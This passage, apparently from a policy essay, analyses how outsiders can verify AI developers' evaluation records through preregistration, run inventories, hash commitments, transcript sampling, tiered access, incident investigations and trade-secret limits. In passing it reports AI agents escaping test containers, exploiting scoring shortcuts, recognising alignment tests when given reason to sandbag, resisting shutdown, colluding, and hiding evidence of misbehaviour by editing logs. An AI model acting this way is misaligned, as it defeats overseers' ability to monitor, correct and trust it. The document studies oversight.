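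Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom researchers have when a test is not preregistered. She used a simulation to test whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. She varied the model, the prompt, the questions and the handling of outliers, which produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse effect. Vaccaro studies behavioural experiments, but safety tests involve many of the same choices.

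Vaccaro argues that the low cost of AI experiments is a reason to register them, because it lets people try many versions and report the one they like. She is replying to researchers who think registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. I think she is right, but low cost also lets a developer experiment first and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. A developer could lie in its answer, but that would be a specific false statement that a former employee could expose.

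Outsiders can avoid the problem by registering tests for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol that was tried on 14 existing models and registered on 25 March 2026, with rules for which future models would qualify. Six qualifying models came out afterwards, so the researchers could not have picked the protocol to suit them. A developer can test its own checkpoints long before release, so it would have to register before training starts to get similar protection.

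Registration covers only plans, so it also needs a list of what the developer actually ran. A complete inventory would have a line for every run, including those that crashed or were excluded, with the test, model version, time, settings and outcome. The developer could publish only the totals and show the individual lines to a reviewer. The evaluation harness should write the inventory automatically, because staff who fill it in by hand will forget runs even if they have nothing to hide.

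### Proving that a record has not changed

A developer that keeps its records private could edit them before an outsider inspects them. Cryptographic commitments make such edits detectable. A program called a hash function turns each transcript into a short string of characters, or hash. Changing a single letter of the transcript produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another transcript with the same one. The developer publishes the hashes on the day of the test or lodges them with a service that records the date. An outsider who later reads a transcript recomputes its hash and compares it with the earlier one.

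The strings don't reveal the transcripts. For short records such as a single score, the developer would add random characters before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could work out the score by hashing every number from 0 to 100.

Some evaluation software still lacks this protection. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a tool that doesn't stop people who handle its reports from editing them, and lists fingerprints and signed attestations as planned work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a signed, time-stamped bundle that links the input, the model, the scoring rules and the output. The bundle relies on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing. A similar bundle for a safety test would let a reviewer confirm which model produced a score, which system cards often leave unclear.

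### Reading a random sample of transcripts

Fingerprints can show that 2,400 transcripts are unaltered, but somebody still has to read them. An outsider who doesn't have time to read them all can read a random sample.

Suppose the outsider draws 300 of the 2,400 transcripts from the network test and finds no serious event that the developer failed to report. If K of the 2,400 do contain one, all K must be among the 2,100 that the outsider did not read. The chance of that is

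2,100/2,400 × 2,099/2,399 × 2,098/2,398 × …, with K factors.

For K = 22 the result is 5.2%, and for K = 23 it is 4.6%. At 95% confidence, then, the outsider can rule out 23 or more such transcripts but not 22. (A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the sample size, gives 1%, or 24 transcripts.)

A clean sample is therefore decent evidence that unreported events are rare in this record, since 22 is less than 1% of 2,400. But sampling would be a poor way to find a single escape into a real network. The sample would include that transcript only 12.5% of the time, and the outsider would have to read 2,280 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding it. The limit of 22 holds only if readers recognise every serious event they read. If they miss half, the limit roughly doubles.

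Serious events also tend to cluster, because a model that finds a way out of one exercise will probably find it again. Each exercise in the network test has 60 transcripts, and all 22 undetected events could come from the same one. The model would then be escaping in more than a third of its attempts at that exercise, even though the rate across the whole record is below 1%.

Serious results in small tests are even easier to miss. Suppose the developer also tested the model on factory control systems in only 24 attempts, and the model did something serious in 6 of them. If the outsider draws 300 transcripts from both tests together, about 3 will come from the factory test, and there is a 45% chance that the sample contains none of the 6. If the outsider instead sets aside 12 of the 300 for the factory test, the chance of missing all 6 falls to 0.7%. The outsider should therefore sample each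 test separately and read every transcript from small, worrying tests.

Reading whole exercises would save time, since the reader learns each set-up only once, but it makes the clustering problem much worse. Five complete exercises also come to 300 transcripts. If all the events are in one of the 40 exercises, this sample will miss them 87.5% of the time. Kaur uses a standard correction for related prompts, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ measures how similar they are. With 60 transcripts per exercise and a modest ρ of 0.1, those 300 transcripts provide only as much information as about 43 independent ones.

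### Hidden runs and disputed importance

These tools work well on records the developer admits to having. They do much worse if the developer never recorded a test, left some runs out of the inventory, or disagrees with outsiders about which results are material.

| Tool | Unrecorded test | Selective inventory | Disagreement over what is material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | Reveals a gap only if the developer registered the test | Exposes registered runs that are missing | Fixes the developer's view before the results come in |
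| Inventory of runs | No help | Needs checking against other records | Lets outsiders see which tests they might want to ask about |
| Commitments | No help | Expose later deletions, but not runs left out from the start | No help |
| Random sampling | No help | Covers only the transcripts on the list | Lets an outsider judge the sampled transcripts independently |

*MemStrata* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for language models, admits this weakness in its own safeguards. Its fingerprints and full accounting of failures expose accidental omissions but would not stop a dishonest tester from running the system elsewhere and choosing the best results.

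An outsider can partly get around a selective inventory by checking it against other records. Every run uses computing power, so the developer's computing logs should contain a job for each one. The outsider could draw 300 test jobs at random from the logs and look for each in the inventory. If all 300 are there, the inventory probably omits no more than about 1% of the test jobs in the logs. Invoices, internal messages and the records of outside testing firms can be used the same way. These checks fail if the developer has altered all the records, but falsifying several sets of records consistently is harder than leaving a line out of one.

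Accidental omissions are probably more common than deliberate ones. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the runs that included the January incident. A random sample of the transcripts it searched could not have included that incident, but checking the search against a list of all runs with internet access might have uncovered it.

An honest developer and a competent reviewer can look at the same complete record and still disagree about which results are material. In the example with 30 tests, suppose the reviewer thinks three more tests should have influenced the release decision. If the system card reports all three, decisive coverage rises from 60% to 75% (6 of 8). If it reports none of them, coverage falls to 37.5% (3 of 8).

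Advance registration narrows the dispute because the developer cannot dismiss a test as unimportant after seeing a bad result. McCaslin and colleagues encourage this by giving full marks for one item only if the report states whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. But a developer can still register a poor choice of decisive tests. The reviewer should then publish a separate list and a second percentage, so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from missing results and how much from the choice of tests.

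## What outsiders need to see, and for which purpose

How much of an evaluation record outsiders need depends on the claim they want to check. A bank checking whether a model can sort its invoices has little use for results from early checkpoints. A table of average scores is almost useless to someone investigating a break-in.

| Who | Claim to check | Needs to see | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
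| Customers | The model will do our work reliably | Summary results, methods, transcripts of similar tasks | Safeguards-off models, checkpoints, staff interviews |
| Researchers | The score measures what the developer says it measures | Methods and transcripts; for some questions, checkpoints, safeguards-off models or training information | Staff interviews, decision records |
| Auditors | The developer's account of its risks and precautions is accurate | All of these, within the area of the audit | Nothing in principle |
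| Incident investigators | The developer has correctly explained what went wrong | Transcripts, the models involved, training information, staff interviews | Results of unrelated tests |
| Regulators | The company kept to the law and its own policy | Summary results, methods, decision records, and the rest on request | A routine supply of transcripts |
| The public | Releasing the model was reasonable | Summary results, the reasons for release, the identity and access of whoever checked | Most of the raw record |

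These are typical needs, and one organisation can have several. For example, a bank that plans to train a model further on its own data will also have some of a researcher's questions.

### Customers and researchers

Customers can run their own trials, so they depend less on the developer than most outsiders do. But published pass rates can make an agent look better or worse than it is. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read transcripts from τ-Bench Airline, which tests AI agents on an airline's customer service. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate by nearly 50% how often the best agents complete the same task in all five of five attempts. The transcripts also contained failures that the scores didn't reflect and that would probably be catastrophic in real use. An airline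 that saw only the scores would have underrated the agents' ability and missed the main reasons not to use them.

In other tests that Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. A pass rate counts each of these errors as one failure, the same as a typing error.

Researchers want to know whether a score supports the claim attached to it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out what evidence different kinds of claim need. A report claiming that a model can do something should describe the harness, tools, budget and elicitation, and explain why they are a fair stand-in for a capable user. A report claiming that one model beats another should give the tasks, scoring and budget that both models shared. A report making a claim about safeguards should describe the attack, the attacker's budget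 and the exact safeguards in place.

The token budget alone can greatly change the result. When the UK AI Security Institute raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in a simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even the best score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

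A full description of the method can't replace the transcripts. METR at first put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. After people read the successful attempts and found that some exploited shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Transcripts can also change how a reader should interpret a score. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is reassuring. However, in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. It might have behaved just as well without that suspicion, but a reader who saw only the correct answers would not know that the suspicion could have affected them.

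Researchers need the other kinds of evidence for narrower questions. Someone studying whether a dangerous ability appears suddenly during training needs checkpoints, and someone who suspects contamination needs to search the training data.

### Auditors, regulators and the public

An auditor checks the company as well as the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, including training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A developer could run excellent tests and then ignore the results. The test transcripts would not show this, but the memos behind the release decision, or interviews with the people who wrote them, might.

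Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo, and would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to scrutinise how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't weaken their point that an auditor who hears only the company's account can't verify it.

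Regulators have the narrower task of checking whether the company did what it had to do. Decision records matter most for this because they contain the thresholds, the results as staff understood them, and the objections. A regulator that received every transcript by default would probably read very few, so being able to request particular ones is more useful. Companies have already accepted that governments should see more than the public does. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They promised to share the details withheld from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments.

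Most people have neither the time nor the training to judge a transcript of a laboratory protocol. They rely on someone else's judgement, so they need to know how much that person saw and who paid for the work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on this kind of context. Thirteen gave no information about the testers' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how they were selected or paid. No report covered either subject thoroughly. The sample mixes developers' own reports with outsiders' reports, and practice has improved since then, but disclosing these facts takes little effort and reveals no secrets about the model.

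### After an incident

In July 2026, METR proposed that companies systematically log incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Some of METR's questions are about what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether they would have been willing to do something worse. Other questions are about causes: whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

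Investigators would need four kinds of access to answer them:

- the models involved, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- complete transcripts, or the test environments, so that they can reconstruct events;
- interviews with staff;
- permission to run automated searches over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training.

METR would also like the most thorough investigations to test whether removing part of the training data changes the behaviour. All this could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that shorter investigations could establish the basic facts first.

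The Hugging Face investigation was one of the shorter ones. According to METR's August report (2026), three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned remedies. The reviewers could describe much of what the agents did, but they had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's fixes would work, which matters most for the next incident.

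Investigators can only examine what was logged. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each component of an agent, including its filters, with timestamps and identifiers. The public report could include redacted logs, and investigators could get fuller versions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the model's reasoning and any memory the agent can edit to the list of what to log. An attacker may have planted misleading text in that memory, and the text may be gone by the time anyone looks.

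### Three levels of access for outside testers

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that audits of AI need more than black-box access, in which a tester can only send the model requests and read its outputs. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible requests, so the result depends on which ones the tester thinks of. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

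Outside access has since expanded in some ways. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning in their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of how they worked. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

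In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* with three levels of access. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1: black-box | Level 2: grey-box | Level 3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Requests and outputs, including reasoning; checkpoints; versions without safety training; filters on or off | Further training on the tester's data; control over how the model picks its words; the probabilities behind its words; the filters' responses | The model's internal states and training signals; training towards a goal the tester sets; full access to the filters |
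| Information | Training topics; system prompt and tools; statements about internal tests; safeguards and their performance | Detailed methods of internal tests; configuration of tools | Contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

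Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They accept that the code can be read in other ways.

Many testers received less than level 1 access. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, roughly a quarter of the 20-business-day minimum. The evidence for the deeper access at level 3 comes mostly from open models, whose files anyone can download. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried white-box methods on a closed model.

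The levels combine kinds of access that a company could offer separately. Full transcripts of internal tests come only at level 3, along with access to the model's internal states, but a reviewer doesn't need that access to read an old transcript. For many claims, a reviewer would learn more from the transcripts than from the internal states. Charnock and colleagues say that a company need not choose the same level for everything, so it could combine black-box access to the model with full internal reports.

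None of the three levels includes staff interviews or records of release decisions. This makes sense for a scale that describes tests of dangerous abilities, but an auditor given everything at level 3 could still be unable to tell how the developer had used the results.

### Models that only the company uses

Outsiders can't test a model they have never heard of. In June 2025, METR published its views on the wider question of what information companies should share to give visibility into frontier AI risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, focuses on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. Its definition includes models that the public can also use, because a model's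 work on its own successor is just as sensitive when customers can use the model too.

The framework has 15 questions on capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. If a company finds that too many, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- Broadly, how do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
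- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

They suggest answering whenever use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The public would get a high-level report, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. A separate report has an advantage over a chapter in a system card because an internal model may never be released.

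If Anthropic had used Model 2 for privileged work, its answer to the question about differing abilities would have revealed it within about three months. But none of the 15 questions covers how many incidents have occurred. Charnock and colleagues discuss the value of that information in their text and note that some laws require incident reports separately. Still, a company could answer all 15 questions without saying how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers, which is what Casar asked. It would be useful to add a sixteenth question about the number of incidents and how the company searched for them.

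### The argument for full access

All these proposals give at least one outsider more than the public gets. The general argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Whether a developer's claim about risk is true depends partly on facts it has not published.
2. Outsiders can check only what they can see.
3. The developer has an interest in the result.
4. Therefore, some independent party needs access to the record.

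The premise about unpublished facts is well supported for claims about a company's own testing and precautions. METR changed its opinion of Anthropic's evidence after learning privately about a failed scan and a flawed experiment. The premise is weaker for claims about released products, since anyone can check whether a public model refuses a given request.

*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) shows how far outsiders can get without a developer's records. It uses an outside archive to reconstruct an episode in which AI agents coordinated on somebody else's wiki. The archive contained many requests, but it could not reliably link a particular agent to the text that the wiki delivered. It also lacked the correct answers and the messages that the harness had sent. As for results, the archive showed only that it contained no sign of feedback and that the agents' documented progress had no robust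 association with their coordination. Better logs would have helped, but logs alone could not have proved that coordination caused anything.

Companies are most likely to resent the premise that developers have a stake in what is reported. Staufer and colleagues note that companies facing an audit, in AI and in other fields, have strong incentives to game it and influence the report. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in reports on internal models, because regulators could use a false published statement against them. But someone has to find out that the statement is false, which usually requires access to the facts behind it. A developer can also mislead people without lying, for instance by investigating bad results more thoroughly than good ones.

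The argument for outside review depends only partly on suspicion of developers. An honest company also benefits, because outsiders may catch problems it has missed. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, were off on its contractor platforms for nearly a year, apparently without its knowledge.

The conclusion is modest in one way, because it requires only that "some" independent party have full access. It gives the public no right to the transcripts, and full access can mean that the reviewer may ask for anything without receiving a copy of everything. However, the argument assumes, without saying so, that the benefit of a check outweighs the risk of letting another organisation see valuable or dangerous secrets. It also assumes that the reviewer is competent and free to report what it finds. A reviewer who finds a serious problem but may not disclose it does little for anyone outside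 the company.

### Would less than the full record do?

The objection that summaries usually suffice has some support in METR's four-company risk report. METR also said of the Hugging Face attack that, except where noted, the redactions did not affect its conclusions. OpenAI has also attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. For a minor update to a familiar model, such an attestation may be all the access worth providing.

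But METR knew that the redactions were unimportant because it had read the redacted text. The objection therefore supports publishing summaries only if an outsider has first compared them with the record. "Usually" is also not enough if the exceptions are the cases that matter, such as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026.

Nobody can read millions of transcripts, but reviewers can draw random samples and use software to look for particular events, as Anthropic did when it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the standard of proof depends on the purpose. If a reviewer wants to know whether a coding agent ever deleted a database, a few confirmed cases are enough. The search should then flag too much rather than too little, because people can check the flagged transcripts by hand. They also think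 that analysing existing logs costs far less than running more tests.

Access is valuable because the reviewer, rather than the developer, chooses what to read. The harder problem is whether reviewers can trust the search. Automated readers miss things, and METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Logs are much less useful to a reviewer if the model can edit them, and METR wants companies to protect the tools that record what their agents do as carefully as any other critical security system.

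The remaining objection is that reading records can't replace running one's own tests, and I think it is correct. Records cover only what the developer thought to test, so they can't list weaknesses that nobody has found yet. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

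Running the model can also correct a reader's interpretation of a transcript when the transcript alone can't settle it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that seemed to resist being shut down while it worked on maths problems. A closer look suggested it was confused about which of two instructions took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made this clear. Gemini 3 Pro once broke a rule about which tool to use when the required tool was faulty. This could have been deliberate deception, but the model stopped doing it when the instructions covered what to do if the tool was faulty.

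Anyone arguing for full access should therefore ask for the models as well as the record. Charnock and colleagues likewise conclude that different kinds of access don't substitute for one another, since a tester limited to black-box requests would struggle to find some backdoors even after reading the entire training dataset. Testers also need the record, because someone with every version of Opus 4.6 but none of Anthropic's correspondence could not have discovered that one of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey had never answered the question.

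## Trade secrets and other reasons for withholding results

An outside reviewer who asks for the full evaluation record will often hear that part of it must stay secret. The reason matters because each reason for secrecy concerns different people. The table applies six such reasons to the invented network test.

| Ground | Example | Who should not see it | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
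| Trade secrets | A prompting method that raises the success rate | Rival developers | When rivals find the method themselves |
| Information useful for causing harm | The transcript of a working attack | Would-be attackers | When someone fixes the flaw |
| Security details | How the company monitors its agents | Attackers, and perhaps the model | When the company changes its monitoring |
| Test questions | The 40 exercises | Anyone who collects training data | When testers retire the exercises |
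| Customer data | A client's real network plan, copied into an exercise | Anyone the client has not approved | When the client agrees |
| Legal privilege | A lawyer's advice on whether the results should delay the release | Mainly opponents in a lawsuit | When the company gives up the privilege |

Trade secrets and dangerous details are much better reasons for withholding something from the public than from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because that reviewer is neither a rival nor an attacker. The company may need a customer's permission to share that customer's data, though it can often remove the identifying details instead.

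In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider usually forfeits legal privilege over it, even if the outsider promises to keep it confidential. A company can therefore have a good reason to withhold the advice even from a reviewer it trusts. But the privilege covers the conversation with the lawyer, not the facts they discussed. Sending a failed test result to the legal department doesn't make the result privileged, and the company could show it to the reviewer without the advice.

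Test questions are the one item in the table that outsiders may need to hide from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators sometimes have to keep their scoring methods private as well, because a developer that knows the metric may build its model to satisfy it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), points out that evaluators have to withhold a large part of the test, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training.

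### What counts as a trade secret

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) define a trade secret in similar ways.

| Requirement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily get it |
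| Value | It has actual or potential economic value because those people lack it | It has commercial value because it is secret |
| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret |

Under both definitions, whether information is secret depends on what people in the trade know. (Until 2016 the American definition referred to "the public" instead.) An elicitation trick that every AI company already uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it. Both systems also allow people to work the information out, for instance by taking a product apart, although in Europe a contract can forbid that.

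A company has a weak trade secret claim over a bare score, such as 25% on the network test, if the model is on sale and the test is public, because anyone can run the test and get roughly the same number. The claim is stronger if the model is unreleased or was tested with its safeguards off, because outsiders can't repeat the test and a rival might learn from the score how far ahead the company is.

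Elicitation methods are the most likely of the four hard cases to qualify as trade secrets, if rivals don't already know them. A technique that gets a model to perform better on a test may also improve the product.

The exact amount of computation used in training probably qualifies as a trade secret too, since a rival could use it to judge how efficiently the company trains its models. A rough range probably doesn't qualify if outsiders can estimate it from public information about the company's chips. A company whose executives mention the figure in interviews would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

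A failed safety test is the hardest case. The company may well lose customers if the failure becomes known, and the introduction to the European Union's directive treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business interests. A broad reading of that could cover almost any embarrassing fact. But the directive's definition requires the value to come from secrecy, and the American definition requires it to come from keeping the information from people who could profit from it. A rival could learn something from the technical cause of the failure, so a detailed diagnosis might qualify as a trade secret. The fact that the model failed is less likely to qualify, though a rival could perhaps profit by advertising it.

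The directive's introduction also states that protection should not extend to disclosures that serve the public interest by revealing directly relevant misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity. Telling customers that a model passed a test it failed might be wrongdoing, though the failure itself is not.

These are interpretations of the definitions, and a judge could disagree with any of the four. Trade-secret status alone also does not determine whether a company can withhold a result. Trade-secret law gives companies remedies against people who steal or leak their information. In Europe, it does not override other laws that require disclosure, and it allows trade secrets to be handed over in an audit required by law, although the auditor may still have to keep them confidential. A fact that fails the definition can still be commercially sensitive, as METR found with one of the passages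 that Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property.

### The commercial argument, premise by premise

The commercial case for secrecy has four steps:

1. The information is valuable to the developer because its rivals lack it.
2. Publication would hand it to them.
3. The public would gain little from it.
4. So the developer is justified in withholding it.

Only some of the evaluation record is valuable to competitors. A new elicitation method may be very valuable, but competitors would gain little from learning that 12 of 400 runs crashed. Many of the facts that model reports omit would also be of little use to them, such as the uncertainty around a score or what result would have changed the developer's mind.

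Whether publication reveals trade secrets depends on how much detail the developer includes. A similar dispute has arisen over training data, rather than evaluation results. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets used to train their models. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection. But LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in its commentary on the case that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries. They presumably thought they could describe their data without revealing anything important. Their example doesn't prove xAI wrong, since a summary may be harmless only because it is too vague to be useful.

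In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not shown enough at that stage to establish that it would win. Yet MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility" of success. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes an appeal, so the question is still open.

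The computer industry has had the same argument about security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that companies long opposed openness about security, arguing that it would harm innovation. Openness grew anyway and does not seem to have crippled the industry. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic predictions, but disclosing a flaw in a program helps rivals less than disclosing how to train a better model would.

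The third premise is the weakest. METR agreed with something like it when it judged several of Anthropic's redactions in 2025 and early 2026, but in effect disagreed with it that autumn, when most of what had persuaded METR was redacted evidence. The public also doesn't have to read the results to benefit from their disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but says low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study these systems.

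The argument for withholding results also rests on the company's losses, which differ from society's. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the harms of disclosure should be weighed against its benefits to society, not just against the company's interests. If a rival copies a method, the company loses. Society loses some of the incentive to invent the next method, but the rival may build something useful with the copied one. If the method makes models safer, the public would presumably want rivals to copy it.

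The opposite may be true of methods that make models more capable. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment in November 2026, it said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could accept that reason without caring about Anthropic's profits. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from slower rivals, so outsiders can't tell from the stated reason which concern motivated the redactions.

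### Disclosure to reviewers who can keep a secret

Even if all three premises are true of some piece of information, they only justify keeping it from rivals, and therefore from the public. If the company shows it to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, rivals don't learn it and it can remain a trade secret. The reviewer can then publish a conclusion without the details behind it.

The reply depends on the reviewers keeping their promise, but Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take proprietary information to rivals. Even honest evaluators will remember good ideas when they change jobs. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would make leaks less likely but comparisons between the companies harder.

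A secret that fits in one sentence is hard to contain because a reviewer can remember it, but some material is valuable only in bulk. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo Research wants to read large quantities of models' written reasoning from training, using machines that the developer controls and that limit how much data can leave. Apollo also points out that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle secrets of comparable value.

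The more basic objection is that the company judges its own claim to secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg describe the people who control algorithms as agents of the public who have their own interests and can use secrecy to hide poor work. They therefore argue that nobody should accept a claim of trade secrecy at face value. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies often claim trade secrecy for information that may not qualify, and describes it as a paradox that nobody can find out whether it does without some disclosure. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that what the companies call intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

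Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with information that reveals no trade secrets. They write mainly about systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants. Under their proposal, a company whose system showed a suspicious pattern of errors would have to explain the pattern or disclose more. A similar rule for AI evaluations could use the number of incidents or excluded runs as the trigger. If a developer had excluded 40% of its runs, a reviewer could demand to see them, and the developer would have to justify any refusal.

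A reviewer given the whole decision would be biased toward disclosure, because the reviewer bears none of the loss if a secret gets out. Drug regulation leaves such decisions to governments. Open Casebook's *Legal framework* reproduces an international trade rule that applies when a government requires secret test data before approving certain new drugs. The government must protect the data from unfair commercial use but may disclose them where necessary to protect the public, and the rule gives the manufacturer no veto.

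### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The risk of publishing dangerous information is greatest for biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote guidance on who should see what, titled *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It sorts the contents of an evaluation into three tiers, and some items may move to another tier depending on the results.

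| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, participants' expertise, limitations, full methods and results for public benchmarks, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\* |
| Trusted networks | Groups such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Detailed methods, fully specified threats\*, detailed interpretation\*, outline of the elicitation\* |
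| Private | Those who have to guard against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private datasets |

The public tier is fairly generous. It includes general risk levels before and after safeguards, and one example question from each benchmark with any hazardous details removed. The three spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues scored, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, included no sample question, so they fell short of what the companies' own industry body recommends.

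Experts disagreed on how much developers should disclose about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their methods, but the Forum found too little consensus and put even an outline of the methods in the middle tier. As a compromise, it suggests that a developer might publish the hours it spent on elicitation, or general principles such as whether the model had tools. Readers could at least use the hours to judge whether the developer tried hard, which is a large part of what they need to know when a model scores badly.

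The Forum suggests sharing the details of a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. It suggests no similar time limit for training data, which it places in the private tier partly because of "proprietary concerns". Because that tier includes information withheld for both commercial and safety reasons, a reader who knows only that something is in it can't tell which reason applies.

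If a model crosses a threshold for dangerous ability, its developer may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks such an ability. Suppose a company runs 20 biological tests, finds nothing alarming in 18 of them and publishes only those in detail. Readers could check those 18, but not the two that ought to worry them. This approach has some justification, because a company has more reason to exaggerate its reassuring results than its alarming ones. But someone outside the company has to see the other two.

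ISED also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. But it recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and decide deliberately what to withhold, whereas the Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that this is safe. In a doubtful case, ISED's approach would therefore make a fact public that the Forum's would keep secret.

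### How METR guards what it knows

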